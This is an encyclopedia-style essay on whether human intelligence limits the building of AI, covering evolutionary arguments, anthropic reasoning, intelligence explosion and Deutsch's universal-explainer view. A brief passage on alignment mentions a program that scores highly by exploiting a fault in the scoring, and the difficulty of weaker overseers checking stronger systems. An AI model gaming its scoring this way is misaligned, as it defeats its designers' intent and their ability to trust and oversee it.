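# Human intelligence as a limit on building AI: whether people can design what exceeds them

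## The two arguments and their terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as calculating, playing chess, translating or writing programs. An old question is whether the builders' intelligence limits what they can build. Two arguments about this start from the premise that human intelligence is low on the scale of what is possible. The low-target argument is that a machine should be able to match people without great trouble, because human intelligence is not a high target. The limited-designer argument is that people are badly placed to design anything more intelligent than themselves, because they would have to understand it.

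"Intelligence" has many definitions. Muehlhauser (2012) defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means how well an agent gets the world into a state it prefers, across many kinds of task, relative to the resources it uses. "Cross-domain" excludes systems that are good at only one kind of task, such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which was very strong at chess but could not play checkers (Centauri Dreams, *Can Social Insects Have a Civilization?*, 2015). For many purposes, the simpler term "capability" is enough. It means how well a system performs tasks, whatever its goals, and Deep Blue was highly capable in one domain.

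Human-level AI is a system that does about as well as people across most intellectual tasks, but the term doesn't specify which people. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building the most capable general systems, distinguishes four levels: AI that works at the level of an average person, AI that matches experts on most tasks, AI that does roughly all intellectual work on its own at or beyond expert level, and AI that outperforms the collective expertise of humanity. The comparison also depends on how performance is averaged. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) points out that on one formal definition, which averages performance over all possible problems, AI was already smarter than any human when the paper appeared, since a person can learn only a few domains. The paper calls this result "somewhat controversial". Superhuman AI does better than the best people, but the term means little unless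 the domain is specified, since a system like Deep Blue could be superhuman at chess and unable to do anything else.

Limited AI is a system that its makers keep narrow, or keep at or below human ability, by design or by choice. Deep Blue was limited because nobody had built it to do more, but other systems have to be held back. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) notes that video game designers deliberately stop the computer's characters from knowing where every weapon is, and that AI tends to pass human performance soon after reaching it. Holding a machine exactly at the human level is hard because a full specification of that level would have to include which questions a person can answer in a given time, and what answers they would give. Anyone who had this specification could use it to make a machine pass the Turing test, in which a judge must mistake the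 machine for a person in conversation. The paper therefore concludes that specifying human limits is at least as hard as passing the test.

### The arguments in steps

The low-target argument:

1. Human intelligence is low among possible intelligences, near the least that can sustain a technological civilization. (Shared premise.)
2. The lower a level of ability lies among the possible ones, the less it takes to build a machine that reaches it.
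3. So human-level AI should be within reach of human builders.

The limited-designer argument:

1. Human intelligence is low among possible intelligences. (Shared premise.)
2. The people who must design AI have only human intelligence.
3. Designers can fully understand or check only systems that are no more intelligent than they are.
4. So a great many possible systems lie beyond what their designers could fully understand or check.

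The shared premise has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form, which is all the limited-designer argument needs, is that intelligence far above the human level is possible. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) defends it by noting that other possible systems need not share the brain's constraints, such as those on cell count, energy, signalling frequency and memory. It adds that people and species already differ widely in ability, and that machines have approached or passed people at calculation, game-playing and image recognition. The stronger form, which the low-target argument relies on, is that people are near the bottom of the range of intelligence that can support a civilization. The philosopher Bostrom took this view in *Science AMA series* (2014), where he called humans probably the stupidest species that could have started one.

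Some writers reject both. According to Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, intelligence based on language has a ceiling, because natural selection cannot act on any gains beyond it. That is a reason why evolution would stop there, but not obviously why engineers would have to.

Premise 2 is the weak step in the low-target argument, because a mind's rank among possible minds does not show how hard it is to design. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* makes this point with a narrower case. The brains of a genius and an idiot share most of their design, yet it does not follow that designing the genius is about as easy as designing the idiot. If harmful mutations explain much of the difference between them, that difference shows how easily a working brain breaks and tells us little about how hard one is to improve. An article in the magazine Skeptic reaches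 a similar conclusion to the low-target argument without using ranks. It argues that because blind natural selection produced the brain, the brain sets an upper bound on how difficult machine intelligence can be.

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the fullest statement of premise 3 of the limited-designer argument, using an analogy from the theory of computation. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It cannot tell whether every opening bracket has its closing bracket in strings of every length, but a machine with unlimited memory can. The paper argues that people would be limited in roughly the same way compared with AI that is superhuman in nearly all domains, and would fail to follow some of its explanations. It also concedes that the barrier is practical, since people could in theory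 do the same computations given infinite time. This matters because notes, computers and colleagues all extend what people can do in practice.

Other writers suspect the limit is even lower. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* asks whether an intelligence of any level can handle its own complexity, and says that many people cannot handle the complexity of a worm's brain. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy making a similar point, that people already have access to their own "source code", DNA, but do not understand how it produces their intelligence.

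### Why the arguments do not contradict each other

The low-target argument is about the height of the target, and the limited-designer argument is about the ability of the builder. Let *h* be the human level of intelligence, *B(x)* the highest level of machine that makers of level *x* can build, and *U(x)* the highest level of machine that they can fully understand or check. The conclusions of the two arguments, *B(h)* ≥ *h* for the low-target argument and *U(h)* ≤ *h* for the limited-designer argument, can both be true.

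The combined implication of the two arguments depends on whether people must understand a machine to build it. If they must, *B(h)* cannot exceed *U(h)*, and both arguments can hold only if *B(h)* = *h*, meaning that people can build machines as intelligent as themselves but no more so. (If Yampolskiy's remark about DNA means that *U(h)* is well below *h*, the arguments contradict each other, and human-level AI is also out of reach.) If people can build machines without understanding them, *B(h)* can be far above *U(h)*, and people can build machines they cannot check.

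The same notation covers what happens after the first step. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) starts from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities would be a better designer than they are and could build something better again. The paper then quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who calls a proportionality thesis the "key issue". The thesis holds that within some class of systems, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design, or *B(x + δ)* = *B(x)* + δ. This alone doesn't produce growth, which also depends on whether people can design something more intelligent than themselves. If *B(h)* = *h*, each generation of machines only reproduces its own level. If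 *B(h)* = *h* + *g* for some positive *g*, each generation adds another *g* for as long as the thesis holds.

People have already built machines that exceed them in single domains. *AGI Ruin*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, gives the example of the board game Go. Programs kept improving past human strength, though one might have expected them to stall near it once they had nothing more to learn from human players. How far this pattern generalizes is disputed. The essay *The Problem* holds that machines vastly outstrip people soon after they can do a task at all, but a reader objected that this wording overstates the point.

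Both arguments also simplify by treating intelligence as a single scale. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) treats the human mind as a response to limits on time, computation and communication. Machines do not face the same limits, so a machine can exceed people in one respect and fall short of them in another. The limit on communication also affects premise 2 of the limited-designer argument. Because people cannot copy the contents of one brain into another, they tackle problems too large for any individual by accumulating knowledge across many people and generations. Each designer of an AI system has only human intelligence, but the system is designed by a laboratory that has computers and draws on several centuries of mathematics, while the target in most versions of the low-target argument is one person.

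The two arguments come from separate sources, so pairing them is a reconstruction. Davis (2024) comes nearest to joining them in *The Evolution of Humans Was Net-Negative for Human Values*, a post dated 1 April in which he warns readers about the date. He begins with the idea that humans are the stupidest creatures that could have built a technological civilization. He then suggests that a species that had needed more intelligence to do so might have had better odds of making its machines safe. He does not claim that people are therefore easy to match.

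### What "design" can mean

Designing a machine can mean specifying every part of it and knowing what each part is for. It can also mean setting up a training process, which automatically adjusts a system's internal numbers until it scores well, instead of writing its behaviour by hand. The designer chooses the examples, the score and the method of adjustment, and the process produces the numbers.

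People may also expect a designer to predict what the finished machine will do and to guarantee what it aims at. Guaranteeing its aims is the task of alignment, which means making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) describes this task as aligning smarter-than-human AI with its operators' goals. A system can be capable without being aligned, as when a program gets a high score by exploiting a fault in the scoring instead of doing what anyone wanted.

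Three machines that outdo their makers show how far these meanings diverge.

A pocket calculator adds numbers digit by digit and carries, much as schoolchildren do. Its makers can trace any sum through the circuit. It is faster and more reliable than they are, but they could predict every answer by doing the same sum by hand.

An older kind of chess program has two parts, a search and an evaluation. The search runs through the legal moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on to some depth. The evaluation, which programmers write by hand, is a sum of the form *E* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …, where each *f* measures some feature of the position, such as material or the safety of the king, and each *w* is the weight the programmers give it. The program picks the move that leaves it with the best score after the opponent's best replies. A programmer who understands every line of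 this can predict that the program will probably win, but not which moves it will play. With about thirty legal moves in a position, looking six half-moves ahead means 30⁶ lines of play, or 729 million. Yudkowsky observes that chess programs surpass people by a method that is quite unlike the human one and does not carry over to other abilities.

A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is a network of billions of numbers that turns a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word). In the first stage of training, a program gives the model a passage, compares its probabilities with the word that actually came next, and computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word. The program then shifts every number slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous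 body of text. Later stages use other scores, such as how much people like the answers. The finished model covers more languages and subjects than any of its makers. They wrote the training program, but nobody wrote the rules by which the model answers a question. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside trained systems, and has so far explained only part of it.

| | Calculator | Chess program | Language model |
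|---|---|---|---|
| Did the makers write every part? | Yes | Yes | No, only the network's layout and the training program |
| Did they set up a training process? | No | No | Yes |
| Can they predict what it will do? | Yes, slowly | Not the moves, though often the winner | Only roughly |
| Can they guarantee what it aims at? | Yes | Yes, the evaluation and search define it | No |

The chess program refutes the crudest form of the limited-designer argument, that nobody can make a thing that outdoes its maker. The language model weakens the argument further, because its makers could build it without understanding how it works. Alan Turing and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had pointed to this possibility in the 1950s. Neither example settles the bottom row of the table. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* calls the alignment of superhuman general systems "a real, unsolved problem", because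 existing techniques rely on human supervision. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* relays an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a $1 trillion company and has to choose an adult to run it. The child can interview candidates, but they know far better than the child what a good answer sounds like. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* raises a difficulty that would remain even if the adult were honest and eager to obey: people might be unable to give sensible instructions to an AI far more intelligent than they are in every respect.

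There are four views on these arguments. The first is that human intelligence is a low target. The second is that people can understand anything, so they are not limited in the way the limited-designer argument requires. The third is that limited AI is easier to build than AI that is superhuman in nearly all domains, and is enough for what people want. The fourth is that aligning AI takes more intelligence than building it. The views differ on whether makers must understand what they make, whether a designer can approve a successor it cannot predict, and whether weaker judges can check stronger systems.

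## The view that human intelligence is a low target

This view usually starts from Bostrom's remark about humans as the stupidest species able to start a civilization, which also appears in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*. His reason is that humans filled this niche "because we got there first", not because they were especially well adapted to it. The first species to start a civilization needs only enough ability to start one.

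The Technically Exists blog post *How intelligent are we?* bases its argument for this view on timing. Evolution took about 50 million years to get from the brains of rat-like animals to those of chimpanzees, with major changes in structure, and then only about 5 million to get to human brains, with minor ones. It would be odd if that last stage had happened to end just as civilization began. Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago, too recently for evolution to have added much since. If a less intelligent ancestor had been capable of starting a civilization, it would have done so, and the people wondering about this today would have that ancestor's brain. So a species that has only recently built a civilization should expect to be close to the minimum intelligence needed to build one.

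A rough calculation puts humans near the minimum, though perhaps not at it. If ability rose steadily over those 5 million years, the 12,000 years since farming began account for about one four-hundredth of the rise. But people may have had the ability long before they used it. According to Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, people have looked modern for about 200,000 years but began to act modern only about 50,000 years ago. If the ability is as old as the modern look, the delay before farming was 188,000 years, which accounts for just under 4% of the rise.

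This leaves open how far intelligence can rise above the human level. Yudkowsky looks for signs of a ceiling in human evolution and finds none. If each gain in intelligence had required far more natural selection than the one before, other species should have been catching up. Chimpanzees, for example, should have developed a simple protolanguage in the time human ancestors took to get from protolanguage to full syntax. Instead, humans pulled far ahead. He admits that selection on brains probably intensified along the human line, which would make later gains look easier than they were. But human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, and he thinks a few hundred thousand generations are too few for evolution to have built much that was new and complex.

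### The argument from evolution

Human intelligence could be near the minimum and still be hard to build. To argue that it is not hard, holders of the view usually point out that evolution has already built it. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible long before people managed it.

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) bases the argument on two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, people can produce human-level AI before long, by which Chalmers means within centuries. Engineers have foresight and evolution does not, so they should be able to do the same thing much faster. Chalmers adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so anyone who thinks evolution had supernatural help or extraordinary luck has to reject the first. In 2010 he wrote that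 human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, take the argument apart more finely. Their main version runs:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
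4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

They grant the first and last premises. The step from evolution to engineers requires some confidence in engineers, which must come from outside the argument. Too much confidence makes the argument pointless, because sufficiently clever engineers would solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution.

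Engineers could get round this by copying evolution. A genetic algorithm is a program that makes varied copies of candidate programs, keeps those that score best and repeats. If computers could run one with as much selection as natural history involved, the engineers would not need to be clever. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing power required by counting neurons. About 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, as in a fruit fly, have 10²⁴ neurons in total, which they raise to 10²⁵ to cover other animals. Simulating one neuron takes about a thousand operations per second in very simple models and around 10¹⁰ in the most detailed ones. Compressing a billion years into one year multiplies the total by 10⁹, so the upper estimate is 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰ = 10⁴⁴ operations per second. They put the lower estimate at 10³¹, though the least demanding models they mention would give something nearer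 10³⁴.

When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, the fastest supercomputer reached 10¹⁶. They assumed that computers improve tenfold every 6.7 years, so a century of progress would multiply that figure by about 10¹⁵ and only just reach the bottom of the range. Engineers could need much less computation than evolution did, since natural selection also worked on immune systems and other traits unrelated to intelligence, and it keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. But Shulman and Bostrom cannot say whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they doubt that this version of the argument succeeds. The remaining version concerns the difficulty of the problem.

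### Luck, and what survivors can infer from it

Shulman and Bostrom think the premise that human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce is much less safe than it looks, even though evolution did produce it. Their reason is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only beings intelligent enough to ask a question can observe the evidence on it.

They compare two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life develops it. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, as people on Earth do, because every evolved civilization finds this, however unlikely its existence was.

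How badly this damages the argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, one reasons as if one were a random sample from all observers in some relevant class. Some philosophers add the Self-Indication Assumption, which favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom show the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. Someone wakes up and finds that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under self-sampling alone, she was certain to be there if the coin landed heads and had a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 1/(1 + 1/100), or 100/101. If she adds self-indication, she starts out thinking tails 100 times likelier, because it creates 100 times as many people, and the two factors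 cancel to leave even odds.

The two approaches give very different results for evolution. Under self-sampling, the fact that humans evolved favours neither scenario. Self-indication favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so someone who accepts it should still bet on Non-hard Intelligence even if all other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one. This is a strong conclusion to draw from almost no evidence. The same rule implies that the world certainly contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as one starts by giving that idea a nonzero probability. Anyone who finds these implications hard to accept has to look at other evidence in the evolutionary record.

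Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, is useful evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. The selection effect guarantees that observers will find each necessary step in their own ancestry, but not that they will find it anywhere else. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose line split from the human one about 300 million years ago, and elephants, whose line split about 100 million years ago, also have impressive abilities. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. So getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's probably did not require an extremely unlikely event.

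Shulman, in slides on the same subject, leaves three readings of this evidence open: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, there may be one hard step between the crow's level and the human one, or the wormlike ancestor may by luck have had a kind of brain that extends unusually well. His paper with Bostrom gives a precedent for such luck. Eyes evolved many times, but every lineage with eyes uses light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. No other species has reached the human level, but this is weak evidence that the step is hard, because the first species to take it may stop the rest. Humans, for example, caused mass extinctions and took over the niche.

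The timing of evolution on Earth counts against the view that human intelligence is a low target. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took roughly 4 billion years to appear on a planet that will probably be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in total. There is no particular reason why intelligence should typically take about as long to evolve as a planet stays habitable. If it typically took much less time, it should have appeared while Earth was young. Carter concluded that it probably takes much longer, so most planets like Earth never produce intelligence.

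But the same kind of reasoning limits how many lucky steps there can have been. The economist Robin Hanson imagines people who each have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. In their runs, a lock that takes a hundred hours on average opens about as quickly as one that takes an hour, because slower attempts run out of time. The hard locks divide the hour into roughly equal gaps, including the time left over at the end, so a long leftover means there were few hard locks.

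Intelligence evolved on Earth with about 1.1 billion habitable years to spare. If a planet has to pass *n* hard steps in order, its chance of finishing within a time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Of the planets that finish within 5.5 billion years, the share that finish within 4.4 billion is therefore (4.4/5.5)ⁿ, or 0.8ⁿ. With seven steps this is 21%, the figure Hanson reports. With a hundred steps it is about two in ten billion, so a long chain of lucky accidents is very hard to reconcile with Earth's timeline. Shulman and Bostrom add that probably at most one hard step occurred in the roughly 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split.

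That restores a good part of the support that the selection effect removed. Evolution probably did not need hundreds of very unlikely steps to get from early nervous systems to human brains. It may still have needed one, and the evidence does not rule out that it came between apes and people, the part of the path that AI's builders would most like to know about. Shulman and Bostrom describe the support under self-sampling as mixed and perhaps moderate.

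### Why holders see no stop at the human level

This leaves open whether machines will stop at about the human level. The classic reason to expect them to go further is Good's argument, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), that a machine far ahead of people would also design better machines. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to control it. Bookmate reproduces this proviso, but Chalmers and Yudkowsky both leave it out when they quote the passage. The proviso matters here because the low-target argument is about capability and gives no reason to expect docility.

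Good begins with a machine that is already far more intelligent than people, so his argument does not explain how anyone would build the first one. Chalmers addresses this with the idea of an "extendible method", which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He argues that if people produce human-level AI at all, they will do it by an extendible method or soon find one, and that extending it will produce AI above the human level.

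Some methods of creating human-level intelligence are not extendible. Biological reproduction creates it, but, as Chalmers notes, better sex does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation, which simulates a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, has the same limit, because making an accurate simulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Emulation is the purest case of the low-target argument, since it needs only the ability to copy. Chalmers thinks emulations would still help people get beyond the human level, because people could run them faster or in large groups, modify them and study them. Programs are more extendible, since programmers can nearly always improve them, and if a learning process reaches the human level, they can improve the algorithm or train it for longer.

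An opponent could answer that human builders reach a limit exactly at their own level of intelligence. Chalmers finds this implausible, and it would be if it were a coincidence. But the limited-designer argument can explain the limit without coincidence if designers have to understand what they build. Extending a learning process gets past that limit only if people can extend it without understanding the result.

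Chalmers considers other ways the process might fail. There might be a ceiling on intelligence not far above people, but he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to one. (Those who believe that people can already understand anything have a different view of the ceiling.) Diminishing returns worry him more. Suppose the first gain in intelligence is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on. The gains never stop, but together they raise intelligence by only about 21%. Chalmers replies that small differences among people already produce large differences in what they design. For example, Alan Turing designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing important. The comparison is suggestive, but it concerns people who share nearly all their biology, so it is weak evidence of how returns would behave at levels nobody has reached.

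Chalmers reserves the word "defeater" for anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have. A war or a shortage of resources could do this. So could a lack of motivation, if people decided not to build such systems or acted to stop others from building them, or if the systems saw no advantage in creating successors. Chalmers considers motivation the most likely obstacle. When he discussed it with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent such research, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build such systems first.

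### Objections and replies

The timing argument assumes that civilization began soon after people became intelligent enough for it. In an online exchange in 2025, one participant argued that the history of farming is evidence against this. People began growing wheat, barley and lentils in the Fertile Crescent around 10,000 BCE, and corn, beans and squash in central Mexico between about 9,000 and 7,000 BCE, after the sea had cut off the Americas. Between ten and thirteen groups invented farming separately within a few thousand years. People had already lived in the Fertile Crescent for 40,000 years or more without farming. So many isolated populations are unlikely to have become more intelligent at the same time. The evidence better fits the archaeologist Peter Bellwood's hypothesis that farming required the stable climate that followed the last ice age.

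The reply is that even if the climate was the trigger, the ice age was short compared with human evolution. It lasted from about 115,000 to 12,000 years ago, while most of the evolution from apes to humans took place over periods of between 100,000 and 10 million years. The cold could have held people back only for the last small part of that. If they already had the ability before the ice age, they should have started farming then, but archaeologists have found no farming tools from that time. Perhaps they were just short of the threshold, or perhaps selection changed during the ice age.

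This seems enough to support the weaker claim, because a delay of 100,000 years is 2% of the 5 million years in the timing argument. But the reply treats the absence of early farming as evidence that people lacked the intelligence for it, and small populations or too little inherited knowledge could also explain that absence. If people lacked knowledge, the minimum for civilization depends on culture as well as the brain's ability.

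People who hold this view sometimes expect a machine that reaches the level of the dullest people to pass the most brilliant soon afterwards, because the two groups' brains are so alike. The objection from AI Impacts about harmful mutations applies here too. AI Impacts illustrates it with a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely crawl because their fuel tanks are broken. Someone building a first car that can't yet reach walking pace might conclude from the yard that high speed is only a small step away. But repairing a broken rocket car takes an afternoon, because nearly all the design work is done, while inventing one might take two centuries. A reader asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of a given design, as brilliant people are better copies of the human one. Katja Grace, who wrote the piece, answered that the best AI is by definition the best design anyone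 has, so there is no stock of broken versions to repair.

Her objection succeeds against the argument from dull and brilliant people. The low-target argument can instead use the gap between apes and humans, which comes from changes that selection kept rather than from damage. That gap also seems small, if Yudkowsky is right about scaled-up chimpanzee brains. But the rocket car example still poses a problem, because an engineer would have to build something equivalent to an ape before taking the short step to a human, and that may be most of the work.

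Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, rejects the idea of a step up from human intelligence. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he argues that intelligence is a bundle of many abilities and that nobody can rank species on a single line. Squirrels, for example, remember where they put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He also holds that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a general mind will perform worse than specialized ones, and he asks why humans could not already be at the maximum.

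Much of this is right, and it undermines talk of "low" and "high" intelligence, but the low-target argument can survive without a single scale. Shulman and Bostrom define human-level AI as matching or exceeding people in virtually all domains of interest, which requires many comparisons but no overall score. Chalmers restates the case for going beyond human level in similar terms. Let *G* be a specific ability, such as programming, and suppose that people can build a system with *r* times as much *G* as they have, where *r* is greater than 1. If greater *G* always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with *G*, then *n* generations multiply it by at least *r*ⁿ. With *r* = 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. Whether other abilities also increase depends on how closely they correlate with *G*, which Chalmers calls an open question. Kelly's point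 about trade-offs does not settle it, since a machine could be worse than specialized systems at every task and still outperform people at all of them. His question about whether human intelligence is the maximum requires a scale that has a maximum, as he partly concedes by setting aside the problem of a single scale to ask it.

The last objection is that the minimum intelligence needed for civilization does not establish how hard that much intelligence is to engineer. Proponents of the view reply with the evolutionary argument, which puts an upper bound on the difficulty. The bound is loose, at 10⁴⁴ operations per second, and it holds only if intelligence did not evolve on Earth through extraordinary luck.

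This bound also doesn't depend on the claim that humans are stupid. Even if people were as intelligent as physics allows, evolution would still have produced them, and the argument from evolution to what engineers can do would be just as strong. The claim about the minimum adds a reason to expect that intelligence above the human level is possible. The evidence that human intelligence is low therefore supports the prospect of machines that exceed people more directly than it supports the conclusion that matching people is easy.

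## The view that humans can understand anything

The limited-designer and low-target arguments both assume that intelligence far above the human level is possible. The physicist David Deutsch denies this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), at least where intelligence means the ability to understand. He holds that people are "universal explainers", who can explain anything that can be explained. If he is right, no machine could understand something that people could not, and both arguments lose this premise.

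Deutsch was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces Deutsch's reply. If Rees means that brains are too slow or have too little memory, Deutsch argues, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He quotes Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I." If Rees means that people lack some quality of mind that no automation could supply, Deutsch thinks this amounts to calling the world inexplicable, which is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

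He expects the same of machines. He guesses that every real AI would be a person, and that AI will arrive in a single jump from something much less powerful. Better chatbots would not bring it closer, because imitation can improve gradually without producing universality, which has no degrees. On this view, no kind of mind is higher than the human kind, so the human level is not a low target, and a machine that falls just short of it may be no closer in any useful sense than a much weaker one.

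In a 2012 essay for the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch wrote that research on general AI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He still thought such AI must be possible, because a computer can in principle emulate any physical object, including a brain. His claim about progress is hard to defend now that language models exist, and the emulation argument does not show how hard general AI is to build.

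### From computing to understanding

A universal computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure, given the right program and "enough memory and time", according to Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing*. Engineers reach universality quickly. After that, extra hardware makes a machine faster or gives it more memory, but doesn't expand what it could compute in principle. Deutsch told the investor Naval Ravikant in an interview that aliens could have faster computers than ours, with more memory, "but that's it", unless quantum theory is wrong. He thinks people miss the universality of explanation because they have not grasped the universality of computation.

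The argument seems to run:

1. A universal computer with enough memory and time can emulate any physical process, including whatever happens in a mind that understands something.
2. A person with paper and computers amounts to a universal computer.
3. So a person can carry out any process by which any mind understands something.
4. So a person can understand whatever any mind can understand.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3, because people can carry out a procedure without understanding it. In the philosopher John Searle's example of the Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. Working through a language model by hand would be similar. Suppose the model has a hundred billion numbers and uses each in one multiplication to produce a fragment of a word. Someone who did one multiplication every ten seconds would need about 32,000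 years to produce the fragment, and would still not know why the calculation gave that fragment rather than another.

A participant in the discussion of Deutsch's passages says that as a small child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, so no single operation was beyond him. But he would have had no idea what the symbols were for, and if he had forgotten a rule, he could not have worked it out again.

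A defender writing as alanf replies that Deutsch never equated computing with explaining, since he allows that there might be levels of universality between AI and a universal explainer. That reading is fair, but it means the theory of computation doesn't support Deutsch's view in the way he wanted. If understanding takes more than computing, a brain that can compute anything may still be unable to understand some things.

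Another problem is that a strictly universal computer needs unlimited memory, which nothing physical has. Deutsch's defenders answer that people can make more memory whenever they need it. In *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, morningstar-daemon (2025) objects that Deutsch confuses what a mind could do in theory with how well it performs. Ordinary computers are all universal in his sense, but they are far from equally capable. According to morningstar-daemon, Deutsch answers that people could be augmented. That may be possible, but AI's present designers have to work without such augmentation.

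### Closed minds and mysteries

Without the theory of computation, Deutsch has to rely on the claim that inexplicable things would be supernatural. In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn had already described how something could be inexplicable to a mind without being supernatural. He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property. Closure depends on the mind as well as the property, so a dog's mind can be closed to electrons even though electrons are not supernatural.

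McGinn argues that human minds cannot grasp whatever property of the brain accounts for consciousness. People know consciousness through introspection and the brain through their senses, and he thinks neither reveals the link between them. Another kind of mind might find that link unremarkable. So even if people cannot explain something, some other mind might be able to, unless all minds that can explain anything are alike, which is what Deutsch needed to prove.

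McGinn has not proved that people are closed to anything, however. Some critics say he shows at most that people would never find the answer intuitive. Physicists cannot picture what quantum theory describes, but they can state the theory, test it and build lasers with it. *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017) defends McGinn against the philosopher Uriah Kriegel.

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. *Cognitive Capacity* gives his example of a rat that can learn very complicated mazes for a reward, but not one where it must turn right at every prime-numbered branch. People are animals too, so presumably they have similar limits. In *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, Chomsky and Moro suggest that some mysteries about language may be permanent. They also discuss Moro's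 experiments on languages that are "impossible" for the human brain. But linguists can write down the rules of these languages, so people can describe at least some things that their brains are not built to use.

Deutsch could reply that rats can't explain anything, so their limits tell us little about creatures that can explain things. *Chomsky & Penrose on the Explicable and Inexplicable* also points out that Chomsky doesn't identify which things are beyond people. It is hard to see how he could, since someone who has failed to solve a problem cannot easily tell whether people ever will.

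The same reply to Chomsky separates fundamental limits from "banal" ones. The fundamental limits include mathematical statements that a given formal system can neither prove nor refute. These limits also apply to machines, so they give AI no obvious advantage over its designers. The banal limits are things people fail to work out before they run out of time or luck, even with help from machines. Designers will probably run into these first, although philosophers find them less interesting.

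### The saying about the brain

A well-known saying states the limit as a paradox: if the brain were simple enough for people to understand, they would be too simple to understand it. O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, found no source earlier than George Edgin Pugh's 1977 book *The Biological Origin of Human Values*. Pugh credits his father, Emerson M. Pugh, and dates the remark to "around 1938", so the date depends on a son's account given some forty years later. Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes* identifies the father as a physicist. Other writers have credited the biologist Lyall Watson, and O'Toole found an attribution to him from 1980. Wikiquote's *Emerson Pugh* credits Emerson W. Pugh, an IBM engineer born in 1929, who would have been about nine in 1938.

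The saying assumes that a brain can only understand things simpler than itself. This would be true if understanding something meant keeping a complete copy of it in mind, since nobody could memorize the roughly hundred trillion connections between the cells of a human brain. But people understand most things without such a copy. An engineer can predict the pressure of a litre of air from its amount, temperature and volume without tracking any of its roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, describes brains as compressing the complexity of the world into a few useful features, and scientific progress as finding more places where this works. He suggests that bigger brains might hold more of these simplifications in mind at once.

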